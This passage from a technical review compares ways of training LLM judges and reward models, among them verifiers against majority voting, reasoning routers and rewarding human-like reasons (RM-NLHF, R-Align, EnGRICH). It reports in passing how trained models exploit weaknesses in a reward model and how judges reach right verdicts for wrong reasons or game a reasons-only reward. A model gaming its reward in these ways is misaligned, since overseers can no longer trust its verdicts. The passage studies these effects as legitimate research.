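where $\lambda$ here is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier wrote up to 2,048 tokens per check and the solver up to 1,024 per solution, so $\lambda$ is 2. One solution with 32 checks then costs as much as 65 unchecked solutions, or up to 66,560 tokens.

With the number of solutions as the measure, checking matched majority voting using a quarter as many. With equal computation, voting did better. On a set of competition problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both solver and verifier, checking needed 8 times the computation to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The test set had 128 problems, so that is a difference of at most five. Checking helped more on the hardest problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30%.

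The quality of the checks also mattered. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the verifier on checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions, and only prompted the other version. The fine-tuned version needed much less computation to reach the same success rate. Both versions write checks, so the verifier must have learned something useful from the fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't show whether that came from GPT-4o's reasons or from practice at giving correct verdicts.

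*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a judge only on its verdicts can be enough to improve it. The judge is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads several solutions, reasons in writing and picks one. During training, it was rewarded only for correct picks. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers when the judge chose among eight solutions from a model of the same size.

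| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | Not possible |
| 1.7B judge, prompted | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B judge, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 8B judge, prompted | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |

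On the two AIME sets, the untrained judge scored about 14 points below counting answers, which requires no further computation. Training raised the judge's accuracy by about 16 points without explanations from people or stronger models. A similar gain in a critique-trained judge may therefore come from its training on verdicts. After training, the judge beat counting by under 2 points on the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, and by 11 points on HMMT, another competition.

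Counting answers works only if different solutions can end in the same answer. The code column has no figure because two programs are rarely identical, and the same is true of two replies to a request for advice. For open-ended chat, the low-compute alternative to a critique is a vote over verdicts. In the only direct comparison here, three votes added 1 to 4.5 points on ordinary chat, depending on the judge.

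### Reasoning only where it changes the verdict

If reasoning helps on only some pairs, a judge can skip it on the others. Xue and colleagues' model first generates several short answers in parallel. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns that answer, and otherwise it reasons at length. About 58% of their benchmark samples needed no long reasoning by this test. However, the short answers can agree and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues' label-trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to hard arithmetic questions, and a rule like this would have accepted those answers.

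Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small separate network, called a router, to predict from the text of a pair whether reasoning would be worth the extra computation. On pairs similar to its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of reasoning on every pair, with about half the computation. It also beat a control that used reasoning equally often but on randomly chosen pairs. That control is useful for the larger question because only the choice of pairs differs.

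Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. On Chat Hard, Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge was right only with reasoning on 22.5% of pairs and only without it on 4.0%. In mathematics and code, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since the judge samples its output randomly, but a router that always chose correctly whether to use reasoning would gain a few points of accuracy over reasoning on every pair and use fewer tokens.

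### Swapped critiques and verdicts given first

These comparisons all change how much a judge writes, who writes the critique, or how the judge was trained. None keeps critiques at the same length and changes only whether they fit the response. The comparisons therefore lack the controls that were most informative outside preference judging: swapping critiques between examples, cutting them short, or replacing them with filler.

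Some of these tests would need no new training. One could use a finished scalar model of the kind Ye and colleagues built and swap the critiques of the two responses in each test pair. For the kidney question, the model would read "The kidneys" followed by a complaint about excessive detail, and the long paragraph followed by praise for directness. If the model mostly copies the critic's verdict, its accuracy should drop far below 50%, because it would give the higher score to the response with the favorable critique. If it uses the critique as a guide to what to look for in the response, accuracy should fall much less. Deleting only the sentences that state an overall opinion would show how much the remaining reasons contribute.

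Training a judge to give its verdict first and its critique second would separate the effect of training on critiques from the effect of writing them at test time. Shah and colleagues' conversation ratings come close to this test. On mathematics and code, a verdict-first judge would probably lose most of its advantage, because it would have to find the error without writing out its steps. It might lose almost nothing on safety and matters of taste, where written reasoning added little and written criteria sometimes added a lot.

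## Training judges on correct reasons when critique length stays the same

In 2026, four groups compared judges that were trained with different rewards but all wrote a critique before their verdict. One judge was rewarded only for a correct verdict. The other also had to give reasons that matched a reference, usually one based on what human experts wrote. If the critiques are about equally long, the comparison tests whether the content of the reasons matters. Rewarding reasons usually helped, and it added about 3 points of accuracy in the experiment with the most controls.

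### Why a right verdict says little about the reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. Suppose a judge writes a sound critique for half of all pairs, and its verdict is right 95% of the time when the critique is sound and 60% of the time when it is unsound. Then 39% of its right verdicts (0.30 out of 0.775) come with unsound critiques. Bad solutions to mathematics problems rarely end in the right number. If they do so 2% of the time and the other figures stay the same, only about 2% of right answers come from bad solutions.

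In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with the reasons human experts wrote for their preferences in the HelpSteer3 dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique disagreed with the experts' main arguments 26% of the time, compared with 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

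Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such cases spurious correctness in *R-Align*. On HelpSteer3 they found rates of 40% for Qwen3-14B, 59% for RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference from 26% may come from the reference explanations, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote by merging the experts' comments. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each critique matched the reference. Its own rate was 5.6%, as might be expected since it wrote the references. A critique that doesn't match the reference isn't always wrong, because there can be several good reasons for the same verdict.

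Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts also reinforces critiques that reach them for bad reasons. These groups train judges with reinforcement learning, and three of them use GRPO, which samples several critiques of the same pair and compares each one's reward with their average. If a judge writes eight critiques and five reach the right verdict, each of those five has a reward of 1 against an average of 0.625. Training then makes all five more likely, including any that chose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring an advertisement for its emoji.

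In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that outcome-only training made a judge's reasons worse. Their agreement with human reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues saw a similar problem in a 14-billion-parameter judge, whose spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on three benchmarks. Spurious correctness hardly changed in their 8-billion-parameter judge, so outcome-only training doesn't always do this damage.

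### Rewarding agreement with a human checklist

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a score called rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on a pair into a checklist of three to seven points. The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another language model compares them with the checklist, giving each match a value from 0 to 1. Each reason can count for only one checklist point, so a single vague reason can't cover the whole list. Rationale consistency is the total value of the best matching divided by the number of checklist points, averaged over all pairs.

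For the advertisements for Tips, o3 scored 75% and o3-mini 0%. Across 19 recent models, the best reached only about 40%. Scores were almost identical whether a weaker or a stronger model did the matching.

For training, Wang and colleagues use a version that also rewards putting the important reasons first. It is called average precision. If $H$ is the number of human points, then

$$AP = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k} \frac{\text{matched reasons among the first } k}{k}$$

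where the sum covers only the positions $k$ at which the judge's reason matches a human point. A judge that finds three of four points and lists them first scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The reward is this score multiplied by 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. With the reasons score alone, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

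They trained two sizes of Qwen3 judge with this reward and with the verdict alone, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The four gains average about 5 points, but the two kinds of judge may not write equally long critiques. Wang and colleagues limit the list to five reasons when they measure rationale consistency, not during training, and the formula above normally doesn't penalize extra reasons at the end of the list. A judge could therefore learn to list more reasons and benefit from the additional computation.

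The subject breakdown gives some evidence against this. Longer reasoning usually helps judges most in mathematics. The larger judge didn't improve in mathematics on either benchmark, while its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat pairs rose from 68.7% to 74.9%. (The smaller judge did improve in mathematics, so the pattern isn't consistent.)

The judges may also have learned a fairly general rule from the checklists, which is to look for specific faults in both responses. The instructions for building the checklists keep only problems and errors, so praise for the winner rarely earns credit. After training on reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the judge's reasons. The rule is useful, but one sentence in a prompt could state it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 5 points came from this rule and how much from the particular faults that experts had found.

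### Models trained with these judges

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark matters less than the quality of the models it helps to train. Optimisation tends to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, for example, a model trained on those scores will soon learn to use them.

Wang and colleagues trained the same language model with each of their two larger judges and tested it on Arena Hard v2. Its creative writing score was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% with the outcome-only judge, which was trained on verdicts alone, and 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons. On hard prompts the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the error ranges of the last two overlap. Training the judge on reasons therefore helped in creative writing, but the outcome-only judge produced about three-quarters of the improvement there.

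Lai and colleagues rewarded their judges only when the verdict was right and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, confirmed that the critique gave the reference's main reason. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. The table includes judges with no extra training.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Average score of the model it trained |
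|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the judges on verdicts alone barely changed their usefulness. Training them on reasons improved the models trained with them by just over 2 points, although the judges' own accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by less than 1 point. Most of the improvement was on general chat. On a test of following precise instructions, the model trained with the 8B reasons judge scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the model trained with the outcome-only judge.

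Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and a matching reason strongly predicts the trained model's quality, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. The correlations for plain accuracy were only 0.22 to 0.38. But the contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B yet caused a collapse in the model it trained. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the six judges in the table give a much smaller gap, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy.

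This experiment also uses a teacher model. HelpSteer3 supplied human comments for part of the training data, and Gemini 3 Pro was given the labels for the rest and wrote reasons for them. Some of the gain could therefore come from Gemini's skill at judging, which the outcome-only baseline didn't get.

RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives the judge 1 point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the main arguments in its critique overlap enough with those in a human critique. The human critiques come from HelpSteer3. For pairs without them, a second reward model predicts the bonus, and its training continues as the judge changes. Removing the bonus, with the same training data and settings, lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores printed for the full method average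 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the outcome-only judge and lost 39%, averaged over four judging models. Its responses were shorter, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the result.

The researchers also found that critiques can easily grow too long. When they rewarded the judge for how many of the human arguments it found, it wrote far too many arguments, and its benchmark accuracy fell. A reward that also penalised irrelevant arguments worked better, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same argument. Longer critiques did not improve accuracy in either case.

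### How EnGRICH extends human critiques to unlabelled reasons

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. In October 2026, Li and colleagues trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. Their method, EnGRICH, uses the critiques to learn what a good critique should mention, then applies this to the other 48,000 pairs.

A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a rubric, a list of up to five specific points about the two responses. A rubric writer learns to produce a rubric from the question and responses, without the label or the human critique. A checker learns to compare the judge's critique with the rubric and mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The rubric writer and checker are small sets of added weights on the same base model as the judge, and neither runs after training.

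If $m$ points are matched, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, precision is $m/(m+e)$ and recall is $m/(m+u+e)$. Keypoint-F1 combines them:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the rubric is the four expert points about the advertisements, and a critique includes two of them, that the losing response breaks the length limit and that it never names Tips. The critique omits the unsuitable hashtags and contains the false claim that the winning response includes the idea of playing in advance. Then $m = 2$, $u = 1$ and $e = 1$, so $q = 4/7 = 0.57$. Leaving out the false claim would raise $q$ to 4/6 = 0.67, because an error lowers $q$ more than an omission does.

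The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however good its reasons, and $1 + 0.5q$ for a right one, so this critique earns 1.29. A right verdict with none of the points earns 1.

When all eight sampled critiques reach the wrong verdict, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH then prompts the judge once more with one of its failed critiques and the checker's marks, but not the correct verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one.

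The rubric writer also keeps learning during this stage. Training rewards it when its rubrics score critiques with right verdicts higher than those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 critiqued pairs, its rubrics must also rank critiques in the same order as the human-based rubric.

### Results with critiques of similar length

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. RC-GRPO is Li and colleagues' name for the reward that Wang and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also reimplemented RM-NLHF.

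| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22% | 70.32% |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by an average of 3.3 and 2.9 points for the two models, with gains on every benchmark for both. The test set sizes suggest a standard error of roughly half a point for each average, so gaps this large are unlikely to be sampling noise.

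Keypoint-F1 doesn't penalise a critique for making points outside the rubric, so it's important to check length. Li and colleagues found that the trained judges' outputs on HelpSteer3 had similar average lengths, roughly 300 tokens. Longer outputs at test time therefore can't explain the gain, at least on that dataset. The other three comparisons don't check the length of the judge's critiques as directly.

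Imitating human critiques made Qwen3-4B worse, although it helped Gemma3-12B. The human critiques contain the same reasons that EnGRICH draws on, so good reasons in the training text weren't enough. One likely cause is that the experts' critiques are unlike anything the 4B model would write. Ankner and colleagues' reward models also did worse when they learned to score from a stronger model's critiques instead of their own. EnGRICH avoids this problem because the judge always learns from its own critiques, and the human reasons only affect the reward for each one.

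RC-GRPO only matched outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B and did slightly worse on Gemma3-12B, but it used 12,000 pairs instead of 60,000 because it needs a human critique for each one. Either the human reasons made up for the 48,000 missing labels, or those labels would have added little. The table doesn't include an outcome-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs, which would show which explanation is right. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, where both judges had the same data, the reasons clearly helped.

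RM-NLHF had no such disadvantage here, yet it gained only 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. The original paper reported a larger gain with different models and more data. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but the result still suggests that rewarding human-like reasons doesn't reliably help.

EnGRICH's advantage carried over to models trained with its judge. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps with their Gemma3-12B judges, changing only the judge between runs.

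| Judge used for training | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdict only | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| EnGRICH | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

### What the ablations rule out

EnGRICH uses a stronger teacher, extra attempts at difficult pairs, and more training computation than the outcome-only baseline. Li and colleagues' ablations give some evidence about each. The averages below come from their scores on the seven benchmarks.

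| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Guided attempts, but no reward for reasons | 66.94% | 68.15% |
| Reward for reasons, but no guided attempts | 68.26% | 69.29% |
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |
| Rubric writer frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.24% | 66.68% |
| Rewards for reasons and guided attempts only on the critiqued pairs | 67.19% | 67.36% |

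The first four rows cover every combination of guided attempts and the reward for reasons. On Qwen3-4B, the reward adds 2.3 points with or without guided attempts, and guided attempts add about 1 point with or without the reward. On Gemma3-12B, the reward adds 1.9 or 2.2 points, depending on whether guided attempts are also used. Guided attempts explain about 30% of the total gain on each model, but that share isn't purely from extra computation, because the judge also gets hints from the rubric. A run with an extra *unguided* attempt would separate the effect of the extra attempt from the effect of the hints.

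The second row is also the best available control for training computation. It removes the reasons from the judge's reward, but the rubric writer and checker still run. For each pair, training can require 32 comparisons between a rubric and a critique. If the pair has 700 tokens, the rubric 200 and the critique 300, these comparisons take about 77,000$N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, assuming the software reuses no results. The judge's own update on eight critiques takes at most 48,000$N$. Most of the added computation remains without the reward for reasons, yet accuracy falls by 2.3 and 2.2 points. The added computation evidently doesn't produce the gain unless it is used to reward the judge for good reasons.

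This isn't quite a matched-compute baseline, since a developer could use the same operations for something more useful to an outcome-only judge, such as sampling more critiques per pair. Li and colleagues don't include that comparison. They describe EnGRICH's training overhead as similar to that of RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, neither of which produced a comparable gain.

The reward for reasons also gives the judge more to learn from, whatever the reasons are. When all eight critiques reach the right verdict, an outcome-only judge gets no signal because every reward is 1. Under EnGRICH the rewards still differ, so the pair isn't wasted. The version with the frozen rubric writer keeps this advantage, but its rubrics are less accurate. It beat outcome-only training by just 0.3 points on Qwen3-4B and did 0.8 points worse on Gemma3-12B. Varied rewards are therefore not enough, and the points in the rubric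 need to be good ones. (Bad rubrics may also do active harm, which would hide a benefit from the varied rewards.)

The same ablation shows that the teacher's contribution isn't sufficient either. The frozen rubric writer has learned everything Qwen3.7-Max extracted from the human critiques, but it gives almost no improvement until it also learns from preference labels. The teacher could still be necessary as a starting point. To test this, Li and colleagues could use Qwen3.7-Max to write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without showing it the human critiques. If those rubrics worked as well, the human reasons would explain little of the gain.

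The last row agrees with the RM-NLHF experiments, where rewarding reasons on some pairs and only verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding only verdicts on every pair. This is perhaps because the two kinds of reward conflict. In Li and colleagues' test, mixing the rewards this way kept less than half of the gain on Qwen3-4B and none of it on Gemma3-12B.

### From no human critiques to 12,000

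In another experiment, Li and colleagues directly varied the amount of human content by training EnGRICH with human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 pairs. Every version used the same 60,000 pairs and labels, and the smaller sets of critiques were subsets of the larger ones. With no critiques, the rubric writer starts from the untrained base model and learns only from preference labels.

Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the judge's critiques improved consistently as the number of human critiques rose, and some of the gain appeared with only 3,000. The rubrics also became more accurate, but the checker barely improved. This suggests that the base model could already detect whether a critique mentioned a given point but could not identify which points mattered.

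This is stronger evidence for content than the comparison with outcome-only training. Every run has a rubric writer, a checker and guided attempts, so their presence alone can't explain the trend. But the runs with more critiques use slightly more computation to prepare the rubric writer and checker. They also use the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, more because it processes every human critique, so the series measures the combined value of the human critiques and the teacher.

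Even the full system only partly agrees with human experts. Without a reward for reasons, 34% of the Qwen3-4B judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with an unreliable critique. EnGRICH reduced this to 28%, and reduced the rate for Gemma3-12B from 26% to 17%.

None of the four groups reports the equivalent of a swapped rationale, in which a judge is rewarded for matching human reasons from a different pair. For EnGRICH, this could mean using a rubric from a question about Python for the advertisements, but such a specific rubric would match almost nothing. A better control would swap rubrics between similar pairs, or replace every rubric with the same general list, such as "cites a specific error" and "checks the stated limits". If that list produced most of the 3 points, the judges would mainly have learned good habits from the experts.
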